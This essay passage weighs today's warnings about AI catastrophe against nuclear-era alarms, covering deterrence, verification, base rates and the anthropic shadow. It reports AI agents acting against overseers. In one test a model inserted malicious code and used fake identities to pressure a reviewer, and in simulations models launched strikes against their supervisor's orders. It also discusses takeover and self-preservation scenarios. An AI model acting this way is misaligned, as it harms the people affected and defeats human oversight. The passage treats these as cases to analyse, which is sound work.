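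Most of the differences make the atomic scientists more credible witnesses than Hubinger and Amodei. They worked for a government at war, had no financial stake in the bomb, and could use well-tested physics to predict what it would do. By the time they could speak publicly, people knew what it had done to Hiroshima. Hubinger and Amodei are describing systems that don't exist yet, based on incidents that did little harm, while their company continues to build and sell models.

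The scientists of 1945 were right about how soon other countries would have the bomb, a question close to their own expertise. But many of them also believed that the world had to choose between international control and destruction, and neither happened. *One World or None* (1946), a popular book of their essays, took its title from that choice. Their mixed record is a reason to listen to AI researchers about how fast models are improving, and to give less weight to their views on how humanity might end.

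### What the warnings have changed so far

The atomic scientists' lobbying helped defeat a bill that they thought gave the army too much power over nuclear research, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists also wanted international control of atomic energy, but the American and Soviet governments could not agree on terms.

The alarm of 2026 has so far had similarly mixed results. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside groups, including METR. Both companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish. The limits Amodei wanted on the pace of progress would need help from a government that has promised not to hinder the industry. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

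It is too early to say whether the forecasts were right. Hubinger's runs until 2036. Amodei's warning about the internet will be tested first, between March and September 2027. If agents can't do anything of the kind by then, he will have been wrong about how fast they were improving, unless the companies have slowed down.

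## How AI and nuclear weapons are alike and unlike

People who compare today's AI researchers with the scientists of 1945 are usually comparing the technologies too. Both technologies came out of basic science and have civilian and military uses. Rival powers want both, and leading experts on each have warned that it could destroy civilization. Neustadt and May's method also requires listing the differences, which determine how much of the Cold War's experience applies to AI.

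AI in late 2026 arguably has more in common with the untested bomb of 1944 than with the arsenals of the 1980s. But people who invoke the Cold War usually mean the arsenals, so the nuclear column below describes the weapons governments have had since about the 1960s.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 | What the difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | Governments | Mostly private companies | AI is harder to restrain |
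| What does a copy cost? | Rare material and a large industry | Almost nothing, once a model is public | AI is harder to contain |
| What peaceful benefits does it bring? | Modest | Very broad | Giving up AI costs more |
| Can it act without a human decision? | No | Yes, within limits | AI adds a danger that the bomb lacks |
| Has it done great harm? | Yes, in 1945 | Nothing comparable | The nuclear danger is better established |
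| Can anyone calculate the mechanism? | The explosion yes, the famine partly | No | Forecasts about AI are less reliable in both directions |
| Can outsiders verify restraint? | Largely, when treaties allow it | Chips perhaps, software hardly | Agreements on AI are harder to enforce |
| Can threats deter its use? | Probably, between states | States perhaps, AI systems unclear | The long nuclear peace offers less comfort |

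### Who builds it and who can copy it

A handful of states kept tight control of the bomb, beginning with the United States and its Manhattan Project. Companies control AI and compete for profit, while the United States and China compete for power. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) draws this contrast in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* and fears that the two rivalries will prevent people from acting together to control AI. Only the commercial rivalry is new, however, since the nuclear superpowers also competed for power. State control did not stop them from building tens of thousands of warheads.

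Private ownership of AI makes restraint harder. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that companies weigh risks and rewards differently from governments and may undervalue the national interest. In a June working paper, Ferguson (2026) wrote that only money and physical limits constrain the races between companies and between superpowers. But the US government can regulate a company in California, while it could never regulate the Soviet weapons program.

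Each new bomb needs uranium or plutonium and a large industry to produce it, whereas a finished AI model is a set of files. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) warned that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. But training a new frontier model is still expensive, and running thousands of copies takes a lot of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Chips are harder to detect, however, because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little about a model that is already public.

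Scarce materials only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Knowledge of how to build them spread quickly, and even poor countries such as North Korea and Pakistan did so. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only nine states have nuclear weapons because the vast majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided not to build them.

Few countries would make the same choice about AI, because they would be giving up much more than a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes, while AI has uses in nearly every industry. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution because a trained model can translate, draft and write software at almost no extra cost. These benefits make restraint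 harder, but they are also a good reason to accept more risk from AI than from a weapon.

### Acting alone and doing harm

A nuclear warhead has no goals and stays where people put it. Even the worst false alarm of the Cold War could lead to war only if someone believed it and gave an order. AI agents, by contrast, choose many of their own steps. Besides the July attack on Hugging Face, Garton Ash describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute let Anthropic's Mythos model work online. The model tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a human reviewer into approving it.

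This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that AI is a repeat of the Cold War. In May 2026, The Spectator's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* argued that AI systems themselves are now threats, "not just humans." But the incidents so far establish only that AI agents can do harm nobody ordered, and are little guide to how much harm they can do.

The comparison favors the skeptics when it is limited to harm already done. Nuclear weapons probably killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and COVID-19 almost seven million worldwide. An article in Fortune (2023) used these figures to argue that AI is a far smaller danger than nuclear war and pandemics, which the Center for AI Safety had listed beside it. The article described AI's problems, such as biased decisions, as "hardly cataclysmic."

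By this argument, people in 1933 would have dismissed the atomic bomb too. That year Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of harnessing atomic power "moonshine." The next day Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. UnHerd asks what a layperson should have believed at the time, when the atomic bomb existed only in a novel by H. G. Wells. There was no easy answer, because Churchill's electrical rays were also undemonstrated, and they never arrived. A lack of past harm is weak evidence about a machine that nobody has built yet, but it means the case for danger has to rest on something other than past harm.

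That something else can't be a calculation like the one that ruled out a burning atmosphere. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and he doubts that anyone will have the answers in time. Geoffrey Hinton has given the same figure, and Garton Ash quotes his explanation: "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number."

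Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI near Compton's three in a million. That is a sensible goal, but no one knows how to show whether an AI project meets it. In this respect, the risk from AI is less like the ignition problem than like the risk of nuclear war, which experts have also had to judge without a theory.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

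Arms control depends on each side being able to check the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 made this hard because it banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are trying to read the inner workings of models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

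Hardware may be easier to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues propose cameras in data centers to reveal tampering, and chips that calculate which country they are in from how long signals take to reach them. They also suggest that an AI system could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, so no human inspector learns any secrets. These measures might reveal where the chips are and perhaps what they are doing, but not whether a model is safe. A developer that lets evaluators in may still keep evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

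Controls on nuclear weapons are also weaker than they used to be. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* calls the old system of treaties and export controls remarkably successful, but finds that it has been gradually crumbling. The expiry of New START is a recent example. Anyone who proposes to govern AI the way the world governs nuclear weapons should therefore specify which decade's controls they mean.

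### Deterrence carried over to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies Cold War strategy to AI through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," or MAIM. The idea is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating counterattack. MAIM replaces the threat of destruction with a threat of sabotage.

Suppose one country races to build a superintelligence. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project, because every country is in danger if the builder loses control of the system, and the rivals are at its mercy if it keeps control. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals also have the means. They could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could hack the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally attack it with missiles. Burying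 a data center would take several extra years, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal employees. A government that understands this has little reason to start the race.

MAIM depends on several conditions. Each side must know how the other would respond, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Large data centers should be far from cities. Governments must be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and must keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists. They should also agree not to fortify their data centers, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

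A serious objection to MAIM starts from what AI Frontiers calls AI's "graduated strategic impact." AI improves by degrees, so a rival has no moment to act that is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. If it attacks early, it risks a war over what may be an ordinary product, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the world. If so, it didn't prevent the acceleration that METR measured in 2026. They could answer that no government had yet seen a bid for dominance, but governments may not recognize one when it comes.

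The objection is stronger because mutual assured destruction deters countries from using weapons they already have, while MAIM is supposed to deter them from building something they don't yet have. Attempts to stop a rival from getting the bomb are closer precedents, and their record is mixed at best. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but didn't do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Sabotage might still delay a rival, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. But nuclear deterrence having held since the Cold War is little evidence that MAIM would.

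### What researchers use the analogy for

Despite these many differences, researchers still look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that do so and concludes that most critics misunderstand what the analogy is for. The works deal with the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

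Some researchers borrow terms from nuclear deterrence theory, as with MAIM, while others look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One of the works concludes from this that rivals will not accept AI rules that lock in one country's advantage. Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, warns that an AI developer should not count on a long secret lead in which to make its system safe, because Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos.

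Researchers also use the history to get bold ideas taken seriously. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people proposed that governments hand the most powerful weapon ever made to an international authority. The proposals failed, but anyone who proposes international control of AI chips today can at least say that statesmen have considered something similar.

Hatz's central finding is that none of these uses requires AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. Researchers can learn even when the comparison fits poorly. For example, many have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most analyses stress that such an agency would struggle with software, which changes quickly and leaves no physical trace, and this problem has helped turn attention to chips.

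The finding is persuasive, although Hatz's selection of works favors it. Each work had to engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI, which would exclude scholars who rejected the analogy and then dropped it. The finding also bears on the same-fear claim, because if people can use nuclear history without thinking AI closely resembles the bomb, the popularity of the comparison is not evidence that they have simply transferred an old fear to a new object.

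### Nuclear winter as a model

Other critics would keep the nuclear analogy but compare AI to a different part of nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Stanford security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued that people who equate AI with a sudden nuclear exchange are relying on an early Cold War picture. Scientists later learned that the slow effects of smoke on climate and food might be worse than the explosions. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI is more like these slow effects, a disturbance that spreads unpredictably through connected systems. They say it has already started, as disinformation breeds distrust, algorithms increase polarization, and synthetic media weaken democratic debate.

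Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction more exactly. The decisive view, which is close to Ord's, is that an existential catastrophe would be a single abrupt event. The accumulative view is that it could also come slowly, as smaller harms build up before a final shock. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of harm that could add up in this way:

- AI systems and owners that nobody can hold to account
- biased decisions
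- misinformation
- loss of privacy
- malicious use
- damage to political, economic and environmental stability

Nuclear winter is an imperfect model for the accumulative view because the order of events differs. A nuclear winter begins with a sudden war and spreads slowly afterward, while in Kasirzadeh's account the slow damage comes first and a shock then causes the final collapse. The two arguments do share a gap, because researchers have trouble showing that survivors of a nuclear winter could never rebuild, and it is at least as hard to show that a society weakened by misinformation and instability could never recover. The accumulative view is a good reason to take today's harms seriously, but nobody has convincingly explained how those harms would end humanity.

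A slow process could also end in AI takeover rather than collapse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing decisions to AI because their competitors do. In this scenario, people gradually lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Each step looks sensible, and nobody seizes power. This has no close parallel in nuclear history, because no country ever depended on its warheads to run its hospitals and supply its shops.

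### Is it only human misuse again?

Some skeptics accept that AI is dangerous but deny that the danger is new. They see AI risk as the old risk that people will attack one another, with better tools. Ferguson, who forecasts familiar disasters enabled by AI, comes close to this view. One way to test the objection is to imagine that no person or government wished another any harm, and ask which dangers would remain.

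AI-assisted weapons fit the objection well. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could guide a similar group through designing and spreading a pathogen, which, unlike sarin, would keep multiplying after its release. They cite AI systems that, without safeguards, beat experts on many virology tests. AI's skill is new, but the danger still starts with people who want to kill. It also starts with people when a government uses AI to find its enemy's missile submarines. Those submarines guarantee that the enemy could strike back, so a country that could locate them might be tempted to attack first.

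AI in nuclear command mostly fits as well. The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is almost exactly the objection, and the article adds that AI makes humans more likely to start one. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that AI is arriving while the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals. American plans to speed up military decisions with AI extend to the communications network for nuclear forces.

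Experiments suggest one way this could go wrong. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were games played by models that are now old, and nobody has given such a model control of real missiles. But if a model did launch a strike against orders, human conflict would not fully explain it, even if human conflict was the reason the missiles were there.

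The objection does not apply to takeover by AI systems with goals of their own, which could happen even if every developer meant well and no government or terrorist wanted a war. Most of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy concerns human rivals, but they write that such systems "do not just amplify existing threats but create new paths to mass destruction." An intermediate case is the deliberate release of an agent with instructions to survive and spread, which begins as misuse but which the person responsible may have no way to stop.

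The fear of AI takeover is about how a disaster would happen, which is a separate question from who would deserve blame for it. People train AI systems, so they may be responsible for what the systems do. When Garton Ash asked Anthropic's Claude whether OpenAI's agents had been wrong to attack Hugging Face, it said yes but resisted blaming the agents, and it may have been right about blame. But the designers of Castle Bravo were responsible for its fallout, and nobody would describe the fallout as an attack on the Marshall Islands.

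The objection is more convincing about the rivalry that drives the haste. During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red," and Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar reasoning in an AI race, where officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. That rivalry is old, and reducing it would also reduce the risk of takeover. But the possibility that the other side might not be human is new. Mueller's case for calm about nuclear war relies on cautious leaders on both sides. An AI system might try to keep itself running, but it would not need cities, harvests or a living population, so the threats that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev might not restrain it.

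## What a record of failed predictions can show

Mueller's case for calm about AI relies less on cautious leaders than on the record of people who have predicted catastrophe before. He thinks they were wrong so often that their successors deserve little attention. This track-record argument is usually made as a list of embarrassing quotations, but it has a stronger version.

### A century of prophets

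Mueller gives good examples of failed predictions. Just after the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of life was "close at hand and cannot be evaded." The diplomat Joseph Grew called a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world." The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that wars would keep getting bigger. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war that he believed nobody could prevent. About a decade later the Cold War ended with very little bloodshed. In Mueller's account, the alarmists then moved on to the rise of Japan, the rise of China, terrorism and finally AI.

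A list like this doesn't explain why people keep making such predictions, but Ben Landau-Taylor offers an explanation in his Palladium essay. In his account, scholars first describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound. Radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth, for example, would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then describe how the disaster could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, which the careful ones acknowledge. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

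Landau-Taylor also points out that the expected mechanism of catastrophe changes while the expected outcome stays the same. People first feared the blast of nuclear bombs. After the physicist Leo Szilard publicized the idea of a cobalt bomb in 1950, they feared fallout, and later nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor suspects that many people are already convinced that technology will destroy civilization and accept whichever mechanism is current. A more charitable explanation is that scientists were still learning what nuclear weapons do. He gets some history wrong, such as describing Clement Attlee as prime minister in 1932, thirteen years before he took office, but his argument doesn't depend on these details.

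*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes the closest precedent for the current alarm. In October, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, which they expected within six to twelve months. The companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson traces such rehearsals to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the 1990s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, borrowed the title for a series of war games about cyberattacks. In one scenario, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating attacks on its neighbors and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson says cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

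Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is useful, but he objects that journalists treat the exercise as evidence of the threat and that companies use it to influence Congress. People hold fire drills in buildings they don't expect to burn, so running an exercise isn't the same as predicting a disaster. But thirty years without a cyber catastrophe is a reason to doubt Amodei's warning about the internet. NotPetya, probably the costliest cyberattack so far, did about ten billion dollars of damage in 2017, while Amodei fears hundreds of billions. The comparison's main weakness is that humans carried out the earlier attacks, and they can't copy themselves as AI agents can.

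The psychologist Steven Pinker adds a theory of why experts overestimate danger, which Émile Torres quotes at length in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Pinker argues that nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a small probability of catastrophe only expresses the forecaster's confidence. He says that vivid examples and a bias toward bad news inflate that confidence, and that people who spread fear seem more responsible than people who stay calm.

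Torres checked the pages Pinker cites for the inflated estimates and found no mention of either bias. Other biases, such as overconfidence, work in the opposite direction, and Torres thinks a fair account would include both kinds. But Pinker's theory fits well with Landau-Taylor's and Lawson's. Together they suggest that people would keep predicting doom even if no technology were dangerous. This is a much better argument than the list of quotations because it gives a reason to expect the next prediction to fail too.

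### Which predictions to count

Anyone who wants a base rate from the record has to decide which past predictions belong in it. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace devised, is a simple way to see how much this matters. If *s* of *n* past predictions came true, the rule gives the next one a probability of

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The counts below are rough and only illustrate the method. A prediction counts as true if civilization ended.

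| Predictions counted | Number | Came true | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prophecies of the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Warnings of global catastrophe by technical experts | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Warnings about new technologies of great destructive power | 3 | 0 | 20% |

The three technologies in the last row are bombers with poison gas, nuclear weapons and engineered germs. With only three cases, the 20% estimate mostly reflects the assumption in Laplace's rule that every probability is equally likely before any cases come in. Someone who started out more skeptical would get a lower number. A narrow reference class is more relevant to AI but contains too few cases to settle anything, and the many extra cases in a broader class may have nothing to do with AI.

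Pinker groups together the Hebrew prophets, the Book of Revelation, televangelists and computer scientists. Torres objects that religious prophecies and scientific warnings rest on completely different kinds of evidence, even if the message of both is to beware. That is a good reason to leave out the prophets, but not every failed prediction, because Ehrlich was a scientist and he was badly wrong about famine.

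Most of the people Mueller quotes were forecasting politics. Wells was a novelist, Grew a diplomat and Toynbee a historian, and none of them had special knowledge of a new machine. AI researchers can reply that they have such knowledge. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments and companies behave, so part of Mueller's record of failed predictions applies to AI researchers too.

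The base rate also depends on what counts as coming true. If a prediction comes true when a disaster kills tens of millions of people, those who warned in the 1920s about another great war were right, although bombers and gas caused few of the deaths. Counting that one case as correct raises the experts' figure from 8% to 17%. Lists of failed prophecies also leave out the Polish banker Jan Bloch, who correctly predicted in 1898 that a European war would become a long stalemate between entrenched armies, with enormous losses.

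The lists also include predictions that nobody has tested yet. Nuclear winter is a claim about what would follow a large nuclear war, so the absence of such a war doesn't refute it. The main forecast in *The Limits to Growth* runs until 2072. The planet has warmed much as climate scientists projected, although Palladium is right that popular predictions of drowned cities didn't come true on schedule. Of the large alarms on Landau-Taylor's list, only the one about mass famine has clearly failed by its own deadline.

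### What a ten percent forecast risks

The track-record argument also treats predictions as simply right or wrong, and many forecasts aren't. Suppose ten people each forecast a different catastrophe, the forecasts are independent, and each gives a 10% chance. The probability that none of the ten catastrophes happens is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

Even if every forecast of a 10% chance was accurate, there was about a one in three chance that none of the ten disasters would happen, so their absence is weak evidence against the forecasters. If each forecaster had given a 90% chance instead, the probability of no disasters would be 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion, and their absence would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasters had been overconfident.

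Morgenthau, Grew and Wells wrote as though they were certain, so events proved them wrong. Their failure is much weaker evidence against a forecast like Hubinger's "above 10%." If someone had put the chance of nuclear war in the 1980s at 10%, the absence of war would not show that they were wrong.

This is what annoys Mueller, who calls today's alarmists "more cagey" than Morgenthau. If everyone is still here in a decade, he jokes, they can announce that they were 90 percent right. He has found a real problem. Extinction would settle the question, but nobody would be alive to check the forecasts. Survival does little to decide between a person who gave a 10% chance of extinction and one who gave 1%, because both would have expected to survive. It favors the lower forecast by 0.99 to 0.90, or a ratio of 1.1 to one.

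Mueller's problem is smaller when there are many forecasts. If forecasters gave 29 independent events a 10% chance each and none happened, people could fairly conclude that the numbers were too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But forecasts about AI are far from independent. Ten researchers who share the same argument have in effect made one forecast ten times, so ten failures would be hardly more informative than one, and the researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

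Landau-Taylor has a similar complaint about hedging, which he says keeps careful intellectuals from ever being proved wrong in public. One of his examples is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025. When critics took the title as a prediction, its creators explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI with general human-level abilities, and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. The two statements are consistent, since the most likely year can come before the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. But they chose a title with one year in it, which most readers would take as a prediction for that year.

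A forecaster who is truly uncertain has to hedge, so the better remedy is to ask for forecasts that can be tested sooner. Amodei's warning about the internet is one such forecast, and Mueller should welcome it because Amodei could be embarrassed if it proves wrong.

### Ozone and the year 2000 bug

Some predicted disasters fail to happen because people prevent them. The ozone layer is the clearest example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, and they later banned nearly all production.

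The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. A list that records only whether the disaster arrived would include Molina and Rowland's warning as a failed prediction. Palladium mentions the replacement of CFCs as one of the problems industry proved able to solve. Industry did replace them, but companies gave up a profitable product largely because governments had listened to the chemists.

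The year 2000 bug is a less clear case. To save expensive memory, early programmers stored only the last two digits of the year, so some computers would read January 1, 2000 as January 1, 1900. People predicted failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong.

Pinker, a former programmer, thinks the Y2K bug was never a serious danger. He compares the people who said their repairs had prevented a disaster to a salesman who says his elephant repellent works because there are no elephants around. His best evidence is that many countries and small businesses did almost nothing to prepare and had no trouble.

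Torres replies that the news report Pinker relied on was more balanced than his account of it. The news report described much of the alarm as overblown but some of the concerns as legitimate. The US Senate's final report concluded that the Y2K repairs had averted a crisis, although the country may have overspent by 30%. The repairs also helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

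Both men are partly right, but Pinker's comparison is hard to explain away completely. The countries that did little may have depended less on old mainframes, and small businesses often used software that the vendor had already fixed. Even so, if the predictions of general collapse had been right, more should have gone wrong for those that did little. The repairs probably prevented a lot of expensive trouble, but not the end of civilization.

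The two cases suggest that anyone who says a warning worked needs evidence, because "people listened" could excuse any failed prediction. For ozone, scientists had a chemical mechanism and had measured both the hole and the fall in CFCs after the ban. For the year 2000 bug, they had a known fault in the software, but a group that had not prepared also fared well. Ehrlich can claim much less, because the new wheat was already spreading when his book came out.

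Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." He offers this as reassurance, but it depends on people taking at least some warnings seriously, because a society has to learn that an innovation is dangerous before it can decide to restrain it.

### The anthropic shadow

Any civilization that can look back on its history has so far avoided extinction, whether the risk was low or it was lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this observer selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of very destructive events.

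Their example is a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, which may have come close to wiping out humanity. Suppose there were 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with one species like ours. If half of them had an eruption of this size in a given million years, and only one in ten of the species struck survived, there would be 500 species that had no eruption and 50 that survived one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving species, or one in eleven, would find evidence of an eruption in their planet's rocks. The survivors might conclude that the chance of an eruption is one in eleven, when it is really one in two.

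If *P* is the true probability of the event and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the true probability exceeds the apparent one by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1, the factor is 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record gives people no reason for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

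They applied this mainly to natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth. They also used it to criticize a famous argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. If those collisions had destroyed it, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom had already avoided this problem in 2005 by using the ages of planets to estimate that such a disaster happens in our galaxy less than once in a billion years.

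Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect doesn't exist. The example of the thousand planets, which suggests that survivors will be fooled, leaves out what they can learn from having survived. If eruptions were common and usually fatal, a species would be very unlikely to last long, so a long history is evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the bias.

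In the example, suppose a species has survived ten periods of a million years and found evidence of one eruption, and the chance of an eruption per period is either one in two or one in eleven. Surviving all ten periods favors the lower rate by about 170 to one. Finding even one eruption, given that the species survived, favors the higher rate by about four to one. Together they favor the lower rate by about forty to one, and that rate is close to the observed frequency of one eruption in ten periods.

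Thomas adds that a Martian watching Earth from a safe distance should reach the same estimate as people on Earth, even though the Martian would survive whatever happened there. In *Against anthropic shadow*, Toby Crisford had already defended using a plain count of past catastrophes, though he said he was extremely uncertain.

Thomas's argument looks sound for the case that Ćirković and colleagues described, but some doubt remains about what happens if there are many inhabited planets. Commenters on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, worked through a case in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one year of survival, the probability that it is 50% falls to about 36%, the same as if the event in question were rain instead of extinction. Lukas Finnveden found that with two planets, and one disputed way of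 reasoning about which observer one is, the probability falls only to about 38.5%, which would be a small anthropic shadow.

Even if Thomas is wrong, the anthropic shadow should be much weaker for nuclear war than for extinction, because a nuclear war would leave survivors who could study it. Ignoring the shadow, the 81 years without a nuclear war favor a yearly risk of 0.1% over 1% by about two to one. If there is a shadow, the comparison depends instead on how likely a person living today would be to look back on 81 years without a nuclear war, counting people across all the ways history could have gone. That likelihood depends on how many people a war would have left alive.

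| People left after a nuclear war | How far the record favors 0.1% a year over 1% |
|---|---|
| Everyone (no shadow) | 2.1 to 1 |
| 75% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 to 1 |
| No one | 1 to 1 |

A commenter on *We live in the luckiest timeline* thinks that no nuclear incident of the Cold War would have killed more than a quarter of humanity, which would make the effect too small to matter. But the commenter largely dismisses famine. In the worst case that Xia's group modeled, only about 20% of people survive, and we could then learn very little from the record. That case is the extreme, though, and the survivors would have children over the following decades, which would weaken the effect again.

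Others think the selection effect is larger. A student essay, *Nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed*, argues that it applies to any catastrophe that would leave far fewer people. In the discussion *Nuclear war anthropics*, one participant guessed that after a war that killed a billion people, a tenth as many would be interested in questions like this one, because universities would be gone and people would be busy surviving. But survivors would still know that the war had happened. The same discussion quotes Ord's view that selection effects don't seem to have distorted the historical record much, although he thought the methods were still unsettled.

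Torres argues against Pinker that the selection effect is a reason not to take comfort from humanity's long survival. If Thomas is right, people can take comfort from it, but only about dangers that were present all along. With or without an anthropic shadow, two hundred thousand years without a fatal asteroid are some evidence about the risk from asteroids but none about the risk from superintelligence, because nobody had built one.

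### False alarms and the people who raise them

The popular form of the track-record argument covers many fears besides doom. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, lists some of the examples people use: television would destroy reading, coffee shops would destroy the social order, and books, according to Socrates, would ruin the memory. Yann LeCun has compared the fear of AI to the fear of coffee.

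The blogger Scott Alexander argues that people have also worried about things that did happen, and have failed to worry about things they should have, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. One false alarm shows only that false alarms exist, which everybody already knew. To get a useful rule from such examples, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and nobody has counted. An example is also weak evidence when the person offering it went looking for one that fit.

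He admits that people on his own side do something similar when they cite Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine." That example can be used to refute someone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is likely.

Alexander's reply refutes the coffee argument but not the theories of Landau-Taylor, Lawson and Pinker. A record of false alarms can be evidence about the people and methods that produce them. For example, if a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its alarm is poor evidence of a fire. James Lewis of CSIS argues that frightening stories about AI attract such large audiences that each warning encourages the next.

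Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, can show how much false alarms weaken a warning. Suppose that one new technology in a hundred is catastrophic, and that experts warn about 90% of those. If they also warn about 3% of the harmless ones, a warning raises the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 23%, but if they warn about 60% of the harmless ones, it raises the probability only to 1.5%.

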